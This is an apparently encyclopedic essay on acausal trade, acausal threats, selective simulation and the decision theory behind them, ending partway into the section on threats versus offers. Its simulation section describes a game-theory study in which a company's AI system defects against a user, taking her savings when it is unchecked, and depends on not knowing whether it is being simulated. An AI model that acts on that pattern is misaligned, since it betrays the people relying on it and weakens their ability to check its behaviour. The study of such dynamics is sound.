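# Acausal Threats and Selective Simulation: How Agents with Different Values Might Influence One Another Across Possible Worlds

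## Why agents who never meet might still affect each other's choices

In decision theory, acausal influence is a non-causal link between two agents' choices. Two agents may reason in the same way and so reach the same conclusion, or one may predict what the other will do and act on the prediction. No signal has to pass between them. Some philosophers and decision theorists think such links give an agent reason to take into account others it can never observe or reach, including agents in other possible worlds.

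In an acausal trade, each of two causally separated agents does what the other wants because it expects the other to do likewise. An acausal threat is a policy of harming what another agent values unless that agent complies, when neither can observe the other. In selective simulation, an agent with enough computing power chooses which worlds to simulate, and how often or for how long, according to how good or bad it judges them. People who suspect they live in such a simulation may behave differently. Whether any of this gives anyone a reason to act depends partly on what other worlds exist and partly on how a rational agent should choose when its choice is evidence about things it cannot cause.

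### What "another possible world" may mean

Writers on the subject use "possible worlds" to mean at least four things. The most ordinary is a distant region of our universe. If space is infinite, or just large enough, some regions are so far apart that light can never cross between them. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, describes "Big World" cosmologies, in which every possible human observation is made by somebody somewhere, and he thinks our world may well be of this kind. Agents in such regions literally exist but are out of reach.

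A second candidate is a quantum branch. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement with several possible results yields all of them, each in its own branch, and the branches soon stop noticeably affecting one another. A third is a mathematically possible universe. The physicist Max Tegmark's "Level IV" multiverse is the hypothesis that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, suggests taking it as the default setting for a general decision theory, because nobody can rule it out and an agent might care about mathematical structures directly. Finally, the "other world" may be merely counterfactual, a situation that could have arisen but did not, such as the one where a coin landed tails when it actually landed heads.

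These cases differ in what has to exist. A trade with someone in a distant region or another quantum branch requires that region or branch to be real, since someone there has to deliver. A mathematically possible universe has to exist physically only if the agent cares about physical events alone; for Dai's agent, which has preferences over mathematics, it doesn't. A counterfactual situation doesn't have to exist, but then nobody in it can give anyone anything. It can matter only because an actual predictor acts on what the agent would have done there, or because the agent settled on a plan before learning which situation was real.

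### Newcomb's problem, the copies' dilemma and three ways to decide

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. The predictor has left, and the agent may now take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

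A copy of the agent can take the predictor's place. The agent and her exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction.

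A causal decision theorist picks the act with the best expected effects. She gives some probability *p* to the million being in the box, and since nothing she does now can change the contents, she uses the same *p* for both options. Two-boxing then has an expected payoff $1,000 higher, whatever *p* is. In the twin case, she likewise uses the same probability *q* that the twin cooperates for both options, so she defects.

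An evidential decision theorist picks the act she would be happiest to learn she had performed. Her probability that the $1,000,000 is in the box is 99% if she takes one box and 1% if she takes both. Taking one box is therefore worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 to her, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An updateless agent chooses a plan as if it had not yet learned its own situation, then follows that plan in every situation. Dai describes this for an agent that is a computer program. The agent treats each possible universe as a larger program and looks for every place where that program runs the agent's decision procedure, or anything logically equivalent to it, on the input just received. It then picks the output with the best expected result across all the universes. The agent never discards possibilities because of what it has observed. Universes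 where its output makes no difference don't affect the comparison, but a universe where a predictor consults the agent's decision procedure still counts, even if the agent now knows that it is somewhere else.

That last feature appears in counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100 and a trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if and only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $100 for certain. Before the toss, however, a plan to pay has an expected final balance of ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050, compared with $100 for a plan to refuse. The reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that causal and evidential agents both refuse once the predictor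 asks for the money, though both would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss.

The table gives the dollar value each kind of agent puts on each option, assuming the predictor in the mugging is perfectly reliable. In each pair of rows, the agent chooses the option with the higher value.

| Option | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: one box | 1,000,000*p* | 990,000 | 990,000 |
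| Newcomb: both boxes | 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Copies: cooperate | 1,000,000*q* | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Copies: defect | 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mugging: pay | 0 | 0 | 5,050 |
| Mugging: refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

So an evidential decision theorist already accepts a kind of acausal influence over a distant copy who exists, but an agent needs an updateless policy to pay for the sake of a situation it knows is unreal.

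### The case against acausal influence, and the reply

Causal decision theorists think this idea confuses evidence with influence. When the agent chooses, the million is already either in the box or not, and a friend who could see inside would advise taking both boxes in either case. These theorists argue that if one option does better in every state of the world, and the agent cannot affect which state obtains, the agent should choose that option. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

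One-boxers end up richer, but two-boxers commonly reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, an explanation Yudkowsky and Soares trace to the philosopher James Joyce. On this view, two-boxers make the best of a poor situation, while one-boxers give up $1,000 in a good one. The critical review *On Functional Decision Theory* supports this view with a variant in which both boxes are transparent. An agent who can see the contents gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and the review holds that this is the rational choice even though almost everyone who takes only one leaves with a million. If that is right, the fact that a policy tends to make people rich does not show that the acts it requires are rational.

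Suppose that smoking is harmless but that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Abstaining would be evidence that a person does not have the lesion, but it would not prevent cancer. A causal decision theorist thinks that one-boxing and cooperating with a twin are the same mistake as abstaining to avoid cancer.

The main reply starts from the twin case because it involves no eccentric predictor handing out prizes. Exact copies choose alike, so two of the four outcomes in their dilemma cannot happen. A causal decision theorist who starts out 99% sure that her twin will defect values cooperation at 1% of a million, or $10,000, even though she can know that she will get the full million if she cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to ask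 what the second would display if the first, working properly, displayed something other than 7336. Under their theory, which is closely related to updateless decision theory, an agent should choose as if determining the output of the function that both twins compute.

This also lets them one-box while still smoking in the lesion case, because a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a lesion does not. To show that the cases differ, they imagine offering a causal decision theorist two binding commitments in advance. She would gladly commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes her prediction, since that would cause the box to be full. She would refuse to commit to not smoking, since that would only deprive her of a pleasure. In reply to the objection that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, they grant that a predictor who paid only people who choose options in alphabetical order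 would be unfair, but Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes people will take, however they reason.

Determinism raises a further difficulty for causal decision theory. If the past and the laws of nature fix what a person will do, then imagining her doing otherwise means imagining a different past or different laws. Elga (2021) builds a dilemma from this in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. He asks whether someone who cares only about speaking the truth, and is confident of a deterministic theory, must affirm it when asked, and whether someone facing a Newcomb-like choice must take both boxes. Causal decision theorists have published answers, but the question remains open.

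The reply is hard to resist for exact copies, but it is weaker for most of the agents in arguments about acausal trade, who are nothing like exact copies. Let *c* be the probability that the other agent chooses as I do, *b* what I gain if the other cooperates, and *k* what cooperating costs me. In evidential decision theory, cooperating is worth *cb* and defecting is worth (1 − *c*)*b* + *k*, so cooperating is better when (2*c* − 1)*b* > *k*. With the dollar amounts above, *k* is a thousandth of *b*, so *c* only has to exceed 50.05%. If *k* is half of *b*, *c* has to exceed 75%. Advocates of superrational cooperation, in which similar reasoners cooperate because each expects the others to reason alike, need *c* to be high enough between strangers and the correlation to be of the right kind. If two distant agents behave alike only because similar upbringings gave them similar tastes, Yudkowsky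 and Soares would treat the case like the lesion.

### The simulation argument

Agents can also influence each other through simulation. A simulator is an agent that runs a computation containing other agents or whole worlds. Even a causal decision theorist has to take this kind of influence seriously, because a simulator causally affects everyone inside the simulation. Those people may be unable to tell that they are not in a base world, meaning a world that is not itself a simulation.

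Bostrom (2003), in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, gave the best-known argument that this possibility deserves attention. He assumes that a suitable computation can be conscious, and that a technologically mature ("posthuman") civilization could run enormous numbers of detailed simulations of its own past. Let *f*ₚ be the fraction of human-level civilizations that reach that stage, *f*ᵢ the fraction of those with an interest in running such simulations, and *N* the average number that the interested ones run. If a simulation holds about as many people as the history it imitates, the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

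*f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* / (*f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* + 1).

If one civilization in ten survives, one in ten of the survivors is interested, and each of these runs 10,000 simulations, the product is 100 and about 99% of such people live in simulations. Since *N* could be far larger, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilization reaches the posthuman stage, almost none that does runs many such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one. His argument does not establish which. The simulators' motives affect *f*ᵢ and *N*, but the formula does not specify what those motives are.

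Bostrom needs what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from "most people like us live in simulations" to "we probably do". If 30% of a population carries a gene with no noticeable effects, a person who hasn't been tested should assign a 30% probability to carrying it. Bostrom argues that, in the same way, the probability we assign to living in a simulation should equal the share of people like us who live in one.

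One weakness in the premise about numbers is that someone inside a simulation has never seen the base world, so her knowledge of computers may not indicate how many simulations it contains. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2024) avoids this problem by starting from the supposition that one is *not* simulated. Ordinary evidence about computing then does bear on the base world, and it may leave, say, a 1% chance that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people a million to one. That makes the expected ratio 10,000 to 1, even though the actual ratio is probably zero. The paper proves that, on one's general evidence, the odds of being simulated are at least as great as this expected ratio. In the example, one's credence in being simulated in the 1% case is a million times one's credence in being unsimulated in that case. Since that case holds 1% of one's total credence in being unsimulated,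 the credence in being simulated is 10,000 times that total.

### Two ways to reason about which person one is

An agent has self-locating uncertainty when she does not know which of several agents with the same evidence she is. Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that within a single world she should divide her credence, or degree of belief, equally among them. It is harder to say what she should infer from her existence about which world is actual when the candidate worlds contain different numbers of people. *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022) compares two answers. Here, *n* is the number of observers in a world who have exactly the agent's evidence, and *r* is the number in her "reference class", the wider group from which she regards herself as a random draw.

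- Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she multiplies the prior probability of each world by *n*.
- Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she multiplies it by *n*/*r*.

In both cases she then rescales the results so that they add up to one. (Strictly, Carlsmith counts observers at a moment, so that a longer life counts for more.)

Finding yourself in a particular situation can be a reason to adjust the prior, though this may seem odd. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people either way, giving one of them a red jacket on heads and all ten red jackets on tails. Someone who finds herself in red has surely learned something about the toss, and SIA and SSA both give her a credence of 1/11 in heads. In a second case, the number of people varies instead. A simulator tosses a fair coin and, on tails, makes 99 copies of an existing person, all with her exact evidence.

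| | No copies made | 99 copies made | Credence that one is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | ½ × 1/1 = 0.5 | ½ × 100/100 = 0.5 | 49.5% |
| SIA | ½ × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 100 = 50 | 98.0% |

Someone who hopes to influence a person by simulating her can therefore worry her far more easily under SIA. Thomas's theorem holds under both SIA and SSA, but its inputs differ. Given that she is the original, SIA leaves an even chance that copies exist, so the expected ratio is 49.5 copies to one original. Under SSA, being the original is itself strong evidence that nobody made any copies, and the expected ratio falls to just under one.

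Both assumptions have consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads and a million on tails. Under SIA, each person created should give heads a probability of about one in a million, before anyone has looked at the coin. In cosmology, the same reasoning would make a philosopher nearly certain, without any experiment, of whichever theory posits more observers. This case is known as the Presumptuous Philosopher, and many think it refutes SIA. Carlsmith finds the objections to SSA stronger, and he argues that unless someone comes up with a better theory than either, we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion. Suppose a woman knows that she is the first person, and that a fair coin not yet tossed will bring a million others into being if it lands tails. Under SSA, she should be almost certain of heads, because on tails she would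 have had only about a one in a million chance of being first. SSA's answers also depend on who belongs to the reference class, and nobody has a good account of who does. If heads brings one human and nine chimpanzees and tails brings ten humans, a human's credence in heads should be 1/11 if chimpanzees count and 1/2 if they do not.

### Measure

If an infinite world contains infinitely many people in simulations and infinitely many outside them, the ratio between the two groups has no definite value. Bostrom proposes using densities instead. He considers a sphere around a point in space and time, calculates the fraction of observations inside it that are of the relevant kind, and lets the sphere grow without limit. The value this fraction approaches is the weight for that kind of observation.

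A measure is the weight given to a world or copy when adding up probabilities or values across many of them. Physicists who accept the many-worlds interpretation weight quantum branches by the probabilities that quantum theory assigns to them. There is no agreed way to weight universes that are merely mathematically possible. Measure can represent how likely an agent thinks she is to be somewhere or how much she cares about what happens there, and she may use different weights for each.

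### What the agents value

Classical utilitarians hold that the best outcome has the greatest total happiness minus total suffering. Negative utilitarians give priority to reducing suffering. In the absolute form of their view, only suffering counts. In the lexical form, less suffering is always better, and happiness only breaks ties. In the weighted form, both count, but a unit of suffering counts for more than a unit of happiness.

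For example, there could be three worlds: an empty one, a happy one with 100 units of happiness and no suffering, and a mixed one with 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering.

| View | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Classical | happy (100), mixed (90), empty (0) |
| Absolute negative | happy and empty tie (0), mixed (−10) |
| Lexical negative | happy, empty, mixed |
| Weighted negative, suffering × 3 | happy (100), mixed (70), empty (0) |
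| Weighted negative, suffering × 20 | happy (100), empty (0), mixed (−100) |

On the weighted view, the ranking of the mixed world and the empty one reverses at a factor of 10, where the two are equally good. On the lexical view, the mixed world always ranks below the empty one, even if it contains a trillion happy lives and only one headache. An absolute negative utilitarian has no reason to prefer the happy world to the empty one.

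Measure can change that last verdict. Suppose there is one happy world with no suffering and one mixed world with 10 units of it, and someone simulates a second happy world. Total suffering stays at 10, so an absolute negative utilitarian who cares about the total gains nothing. But average suffering per world falls from 5 to about 3.3, so if she cares about density instead, she has a reason to run happy simulations for their own sake.

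## Acausal trade and the conditions it needs

Nobody can enforce an acausal trade, or even check afterwards whether the other side kept to it. An agent therefore has reason to take part only if four conditions hold:

- A suitable partner probably exists.
- Each side can guess roughly what the other values.
- Each side's choice is evidence about the other's.
- Each side can produce something the other wants more cheaply than the other could produce it at home.

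Since nothing can pass between the two sides, each does its part by changing its own region in a way the other would welcome. Trade therefore requires agents who care about what happens in places they can't reach. An agent who wants less suffering or more art anywhere can benefit from what a distant partner does, but one who cares only about her own comfort can't.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives an example. One agent cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives in a world with little of it left. She can use her resources to gain one more unit of what she wants, or to found a happy society full of art and science, which would be worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Another agent, in a different world, mainly values art and interesting experiences. Her world already has plenty of both, but it also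 has a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. If each agent works for the other's values, both get far more of what they want.

### Ten units each

Suppose two agents each have 10 units of resources. Each unit yields a value of 1 for an agent who spends it on herself, or 3 for her partner if she spends it on what the partner wants. Each agent ends up with a value of 10 if both spend everything on themselves, and 30 if both spend everything on each other.

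Let *q* be the probability that the partner exists, *g* the probability that an existing partner gives if the agent gives, and *h* the probability that an existing partner gives if the agent keeps. Giving everything is worth 30*qg* to the agent, and keeping everything is worth 10 + 30*qh*. Giving is therefore better when

*q*(*g* − *h*) > 1/3.

| *q* | *g* | *h* | *q*(*g* − *h*) | Value of giving | Value of keeping |
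|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 21.6 | 18.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 24.3 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 9 | 10 |

In the third row, the partner is very likely to give but would probably have given anyway, so the agent does better by keeping her own units. In the last row, the two choices are perfectly linked, but the agent still doesn't gain by giving because the partner probably doesn't exist. A causal decision theorist always sets *g* equal to *h*, so she never gives. The threshold of one third comes from the exchange rate of three to one. At Oesterheld's rate of a hundred to one, it would be 1%.

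### Armstrong's rooms

An agent in this example gives everything or nothing, because every unit is worth the same. Stuart Armstrong's *Acausal trade* (2017) sets up a model in which agents can trade a little or a lot. There are *N* rooms. Room *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of containing an agent, which wants to maximise a utility function *u*ᵢ. Agents act only in their own rooms, but they can accept a lower *u*ᵢ to raise another agent's *u*ⱼ. They never interact, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want.

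Armstrong keeps *N* finite because it is unclear how to rank infinitely many disconnected regions. He counts a deal as fair if both sides gain equally, each by its own measure. He also excludes bargains that agents might have struck before knowing who they would be, because allowing them might lead everyone to maximise one universal utility function, including on behalf of agents who don't exist.

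Suppose two agents can each help the other, and helping gets harder the more an agent does it. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by *x*, raising it a little further lowers her own by *x* per unit, so raising it by *x* in total lowers her own by *x*²/2. If both agents certainly exist, each should raise the other's utility by 1. Each then loses ½ and receives 1, for a net gain of ½.

Suppose that each agent thinks the other has only a probability *q* of existing. Each unit she gives then has an expected return of *q* units, so she stops when the marginal cost reaches *q*. She loses *q*²/2 for certain and receives *q* units with probability *q*, which leaves an expected net gain of *q*²/2. At *q* = ½ that is 0.125, a quarter of the original gain. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". A partner who may not exist is less likely to deliver, and the doubt also leads both sides to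 offer less.

The effect is weaker if partners drop out and everybody knows it. If three agents certainly exist, each gives up a total of 1 to raise the other two by 1 each, and receives 2, so each gains 1. With *n* partners, each gains *n*/2, so the loss is proportional to the number of missing partners. The loss becomes steeper again if agents give up less by benefiting several partners at once than by benefiting them one at a time, since a smaller network offers fewer such savings.

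Agents with unusual values do badly in acausal trade. Distant traders know nothing about any particular agent. At best they can estimate how common different types of agents are, and an agent who is a rare exception can't tell them that she exists. Her own existence may convince her that her type is more common than she had thought, but only agents of that type have this evidence.

An agent who makes decisions in an unusual way is also under less pressure to cooperate. Armstrong imagines that humanity chooses one person to decide which values everyone will pursue, and by coincidence picks someone whose way of making decisions has nothing in common with other people's. Distant agents base their dealings with humanity on what humans are generally like, so this person can refuse to trade without changing how they treat us. Humanity can't exploit this deliberately, because the choice of such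 a person would then no longer be a coincidence. If every agent were unusual enough, there would be no acausal trade. Armstrong thinks there may be so many possible agents that a lot of trade happens anyway, though he warns that the partners "exist only in our heads".

### Superrationality across a large universe

The rooms model assumes that an agent who gives can expect others to give too. Oesterheld tries to explain why she could, starting from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983, when he introduced the term "superrationality". Twenty participants receive the same letter and cannot communicate. Answering C raises everyone else's payoff by $2, and answering D raises one's own by $5. D is better whatever the others do, but if all twenty answer D they get $5 each, and if all answer C they get $38 each. In one version, the letter adds that the organiser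 chose the participants because they think alike about odd problems such as this one. A participant who believes this should expect most of the others to reach the same answer she does, so she should answer C.

Oesterheld considers a player called Dennis who favours the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", which would have him defect while everyone else cooperates. But each of the other players has an equally good reason to favour a rule with her own name in it instead. If Dennis's reasoning is evidence of how the others reason, it suggests that they are making exceptions for themselves too.

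Oesterheld doesn't think superrationality matters much between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices. In his variant of the game, a postal worker who predicts the players almost perfectly tells a participant that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice then gives her almost no additional evidence about theirs, so the argument for cooperating fails, unless she follows an updateless policy of cooperating whatever she hears. Nobody has such detailed information about civilizations beyond our reach. If the universe is large enough, some of their members are thinking about the same question in much the same way. Oesterheld calls the resulting cooperation multiverse-wide superrationality, and later writers call it evidential cooperation in large worlds.

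He calculates how much an agent should give up for it in an idealised case where the choices of *n* agents match perfectly. Each can produce *b*ᵤ units for her own values, or *b*ₒ units for each of *k* randomly chosen agents in the group. If all the agents help others, each of the *n* acts of help has a probability *k*/*n* of benefiting a given agent. She can therefore expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b*ₒ = *kb*ₒ, so helping is better whenever *kb*ₒ > *b*ᵤ, with no special priority for her own values. With *k* = 1 and the payoffs from the ten-unit example, 30 exceeds 10, so everybody gives.

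The agent she helps doesn't need to be able to help her. By helping someone who can't help her in return, she gains evidence that others who reason as she does will help agents who can't help them in return, possibly including her. In ordinary trade, a seller would have no reason to give such help.

Real agents have different resources and face different choices, so they need some rule for whom to help and how much. Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximise the same compromise utility function. He assumes that if every cooperator likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise function assigns it at least as much utility. A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi then shows that the compromise must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the individual utilities, λ₁*u*₁ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ. If each person's utility is a sum of the values she assigns to what happens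 in separate regions, an agent can maximise the compromise in her own region without knowing exactly what anyone else is doing. Total utilitarians have utilities of this kind, but someone who wants the Riemann hypothesis to be proved at least once somewhere does not, because the value of her proof depends on whether anyone else has found one.

### How to divide the gains

The theorem does not specify the weights. Oesterheld illustrates the difficulty with three correlated players who can send each other cake but cannot talk. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one cake of each. The second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and has three vanilla cakes. The third likes both equally and has one strawberry cake. All three are better off if the first ends up with one strawberry and two vanilla, the second with one strawberry, and the third with two vanilla.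 But so they would be under infinitely many other divisions, and they have no way to agree on one.

Johannes Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem between agents who don't know each other's values or circumstances. Every agent has a "type", made up of her values and her situation, and assigns probabilities to the types of the others. Write *p*(*t*′|*t*) for the probability that an agent of type *t* gives to another agent being of type *t*′. Let *G* with the subscript *t*′ be what an agent of that type adds to *t*'s values by joining the compromise, and let *L* be what each agent of type *t* takes away from those values by joining. When there are very many agents, and utilities add up across regions, type *t* gains from the compromise if

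Σ *p*(*t*′|*t*) *G*ₜ′ > *p*(*t*|*t*) *L*,

where the sum runs over all types other than *t*.

With the payoffs of the ten-unit example and only two types, *G* is 30 and *L* is 10, so an agent expects to gain from the compromise if the other type makes up more than a quarter of the population. An agent who is certain that everyone shares her type has nothing to trade. The same probabilities can include doubts about whether the others are superrational enough to take part.

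Treutlein also checks how far the double decrease depends on Armstrong's assumptions. If value grows with the square root of resources, the gains from trade shrink roughly with the square of the probability assigned to the other type. If value grows with the logarithm of resources, each side has far more to gain from the first few units the other spends on it, so the gains shrink more slowly. Trade with an improbable partner may therefore be worth more than the rooms model implies, if both sides have strongly diminishing returns.

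Treutlein suggests choosing among compromises with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. He prefers it to rescaling everybody's utilities to a common range and adding them up, because that method can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise. But the Nash solution needs a "disagreement point", the outcome if there is no deal, and agents who never negotiate have no obvious one. It could be the outcome in which each agent pursues its own values, or one in which each acts to improve its bargaining position, which lets extortion affect the result. With the second choice, the solution can leave an agent worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

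Even a good compromise may be unstable, because some of the agents may do better by making a smaller deal among themselves. Treutlein proves that if utilities add up across regions, at least one compromise is stable, provided that the agents left out of such a deal respond with whichever arrangement is worst for the group that made it, among those that are efficient for the agents left out. If they go back to pursuing their own values instead, there may be no stable compromise. The model also uses an equilibrium concept in which each agent's action is best given what it indicates about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium in this sense, but so is any outcome that improves on ordinary self-interested play for everyone. The concept therefore shows that cooperation can be rational, but not which form of it the agents should expect.

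### Predicting a partner who is predicting back

Treutlein reserves the term "acausal trade" for cases in which agents simulate each other to reach an agreement. These agents need not reason alike, but they require a lot of information. Superrationality, by contrast, works best between agents who know little about each other's decisions.

If civilization A simulates B while B simulates A, there seems to be an infinite regress, because A's simulation has to contain a simulation of A, which contains a simulation of B, and so on. The essay *acausal normalcy* argues that the two can avoid this by writing proofs about each other, and that this also takes much less computation. A proof can refer to what is provable without working through every level beneath it.

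The essay relies on a short result in logic called Payor's Lemma. To apply it to a trade, let *x* be the statement "both agents cooperate", and let □*x* mean "there is a proof of *x*". Suppose each agent cooperates if there is a proof that □*x* implies *x*, and that both know that both follow this rule. Then:

1. If *x* is true, "□*x* implies *x*" is true as well, by ordinary logic.
2. So anyone who has a proof of *x* can turn it into a proof that □*x* implies *x*.
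3. By the agents' rule, if there is a proof that □*x* implies *x*, both cooperate, so *x* is true.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, □*x* implies *x*.
5. The argument up to step 4 is itself a proof that □*x* implies *x*.
6. By step 3, both agents cooperate.

Neither agent has simulated anything. The rule also protects an agent who follows it from a partner known to always defect, because a consistent system of logic then has no proof of the kind the rule requires.

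Proofs remove the regress, but each agent still has to know the other's rule, and the lemma doesn't show how two civilizations that have never met could find this out. A reader replying to the essay says that simulation is supposed to link agents whose decisions would otherwise be unrelated, and that without it an agent can deal only with those she can prove will cooperate if she does. The same reader grants that it may be hardly possible to simulate an agent about whom one can prove nothing.

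### When simulating the other player costs something

Finding that out takes resources, so an agent may be tempted to trust without checking. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can spend resources to learn what the other will do. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting a company's AI system manage it. If the company cooperates, they split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, it takes all $150,000. Without simulation, the company defects with high probability in every equilibrium, and Alice declines because she expects this.

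If Alice can pay $7,000 for a simulation that shows her what the AI system will do, and the system cannot tell whether it is in a simulation, the bad equilibrium remains but there is also a better one. In the better equilibrium, the company defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Her expected payoff is 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250 if she simulates and 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250 if she trusts blindly. The company gets $25,000 by cooperating, or a one-in-six chance of $150,000 by defecting, which also averages $25,000. Neither can do better by changing strategy, and both do better than if Alice had declined.

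The company still defects sometimes because simulation is expensive. If it never defected, Alice would stop paying for simulations, and defecting would then be profitable. Cheaper simulation would reduce defection without making Alice simulate more often. At $3,500 per simulation, she would still simulate five times out of six, the rate that leaves the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but the company would defect only 3.5% of the time. Above $20,000, simulation would cost her more than the deal is worth.

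Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a broad class of trust games, simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players. In other games it helps only one player, such as the simulator in a zero-sum game, and it can hurt both if cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy. These are ordinary games in which one player inspects the other's program and then acts on what she learns. Acausal traders would also have to infer the program, which presumably takes more effort and gives a less reliable answer. The results therefore suggest that trade between distant agents would involve some bluffing and unverified trust, even where mutual prediction is possible.

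### Do our choices correlate with those of strangers?

Many people who accept that near-copies make similar choices doubt that the same holds for less similar agents. If they are right, little acausal trade is possible between humans and distant agents, because a person's near-copy mostly shares her values and has nothing to offer her that she wouldn't get anyway.

Oesterheld first replies that even a small fraction of all agents can be a large number. Suppose that 99.99% of agents have no superrational connection with us, but that a billion do, and that our cooperating makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate. We can then expect 10 million additional cooperators. But this number alone doesn't determine whether we should cooperate, because our choice is also evidence that other agents who share our values will make the same sacrifice.

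Suppose a billion agents hold her values and a billion hold another set, with the payoffs of the ten-unit example. If her giving raises the chance that each agent in the first group gives by 1 percentage point, her values lose 10 units in each of 10 million places, or 100 million in all. If it raises the chance for each agent in the second group by 0.5 points, her values gain 30 units in each of 5 million places, or 150 million, so she should give. If the second figure is 0.2 points, the gain is only 60 million and she should keep her resources. Making both groups a thousand times larger would not change either conclusion. When the groups are equal in size, she should give only if her giving affects the second group more than a third as much as it affects the first, however small both effects are.

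Whether the link is that strong depends on what produces it. Oesterheld points out that a decision procedure is compatible with almost any values. An evidential decision theorist may want art, less suffering or anything else, and her reasoning about whether to cooperate doesn't depend on which. This makes a ratio above one third plausible for agents who decide by working through the argument. It is less convincing for humans, who may act on such an argument, or ignore it, because of their temperament or social circle. Those influences would link a person to others like her much more closely than to a stranger on another world. Oesterheld draws no firm conclusion, since there is no agreed formal theory of how decisions correlate.

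He is more confident that negative correlations, where our cooperating makes others less likely to cooperate, are not a serious threat. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree, so the members of a large group cannot all do the opposite of one another. In a group of *n* agents who each cooperate or defect, the average covariance between two agents' choices can be as high as 1/4. It cannot fall below −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is almost zero when *n* is large.

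### Can anyone know what a distant partner wants?

An agent who decides to give must also guess what the recipient would value. Suppose that a gift has a probability *a* of being something she values and is otherwise worthless to her. In the ten-unit example, giving is then worthwhile only if *aq*(*g* − *h*) > 1/3. In the second row of the table, where *q*(*g* − *h*) was 0.45, the partner's guesses would have to be right about three times in four. In Armstrong's rooms, the agents would again cut back as their expected returns fell, so the net gain would be (*aq*)²/2. If each side has an even chance of existing and an even chance of guessing correctly, the gain is a sixteenth of the original. A wrong guess that produced something the recipient hates would be worse than one that produced something worthless to her.

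Oesterheld thinks there is some evidence about distant agents' values, though he accepts that it is weak. Most of these agents presumably descend from creatures shaped by natural selection and belong to societies with a history, so evolutionary psychology and the study of how cultures change may indicate what they tend to value. An agent can also aim at things that many different partners would welcome instead of catering to one. These methods are most reliable for values that resemble our own, but trade also adds the least in those cases. A partner with very different values might gain much more from our help, but we would be much less likely to guess what it wanted.

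Oesterheld's practical advice is therefore indirect. He recommends promoting cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection now, and making sure that our descendants, who should be better at working out what distant agents want, are willing to act on what they find.

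## Acausal threats and how they differ from offers

The links that would make acausal trade possible could also make threats possible, such as a threat to punish simulated copies of the target. But when one agent makes its conduct depend on another's, it isn't always clear whether this is a threat or an offer.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

In both threats and offers, one person proposes to do something if and only if another person does something, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains. The proposal is a threat if the outcome the second person would like less is worse for her than some baseline, such as what normally happens, and an offer if it is not. A robber who tells a passer-by that he will hurt her if she keeps her money is making a threat, because people who keep their money don't normally get hurt. A travel agent who tells a customer that she gets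 no holiday unless she pays is making an offer, because refusing would leave her no worse off than usual.

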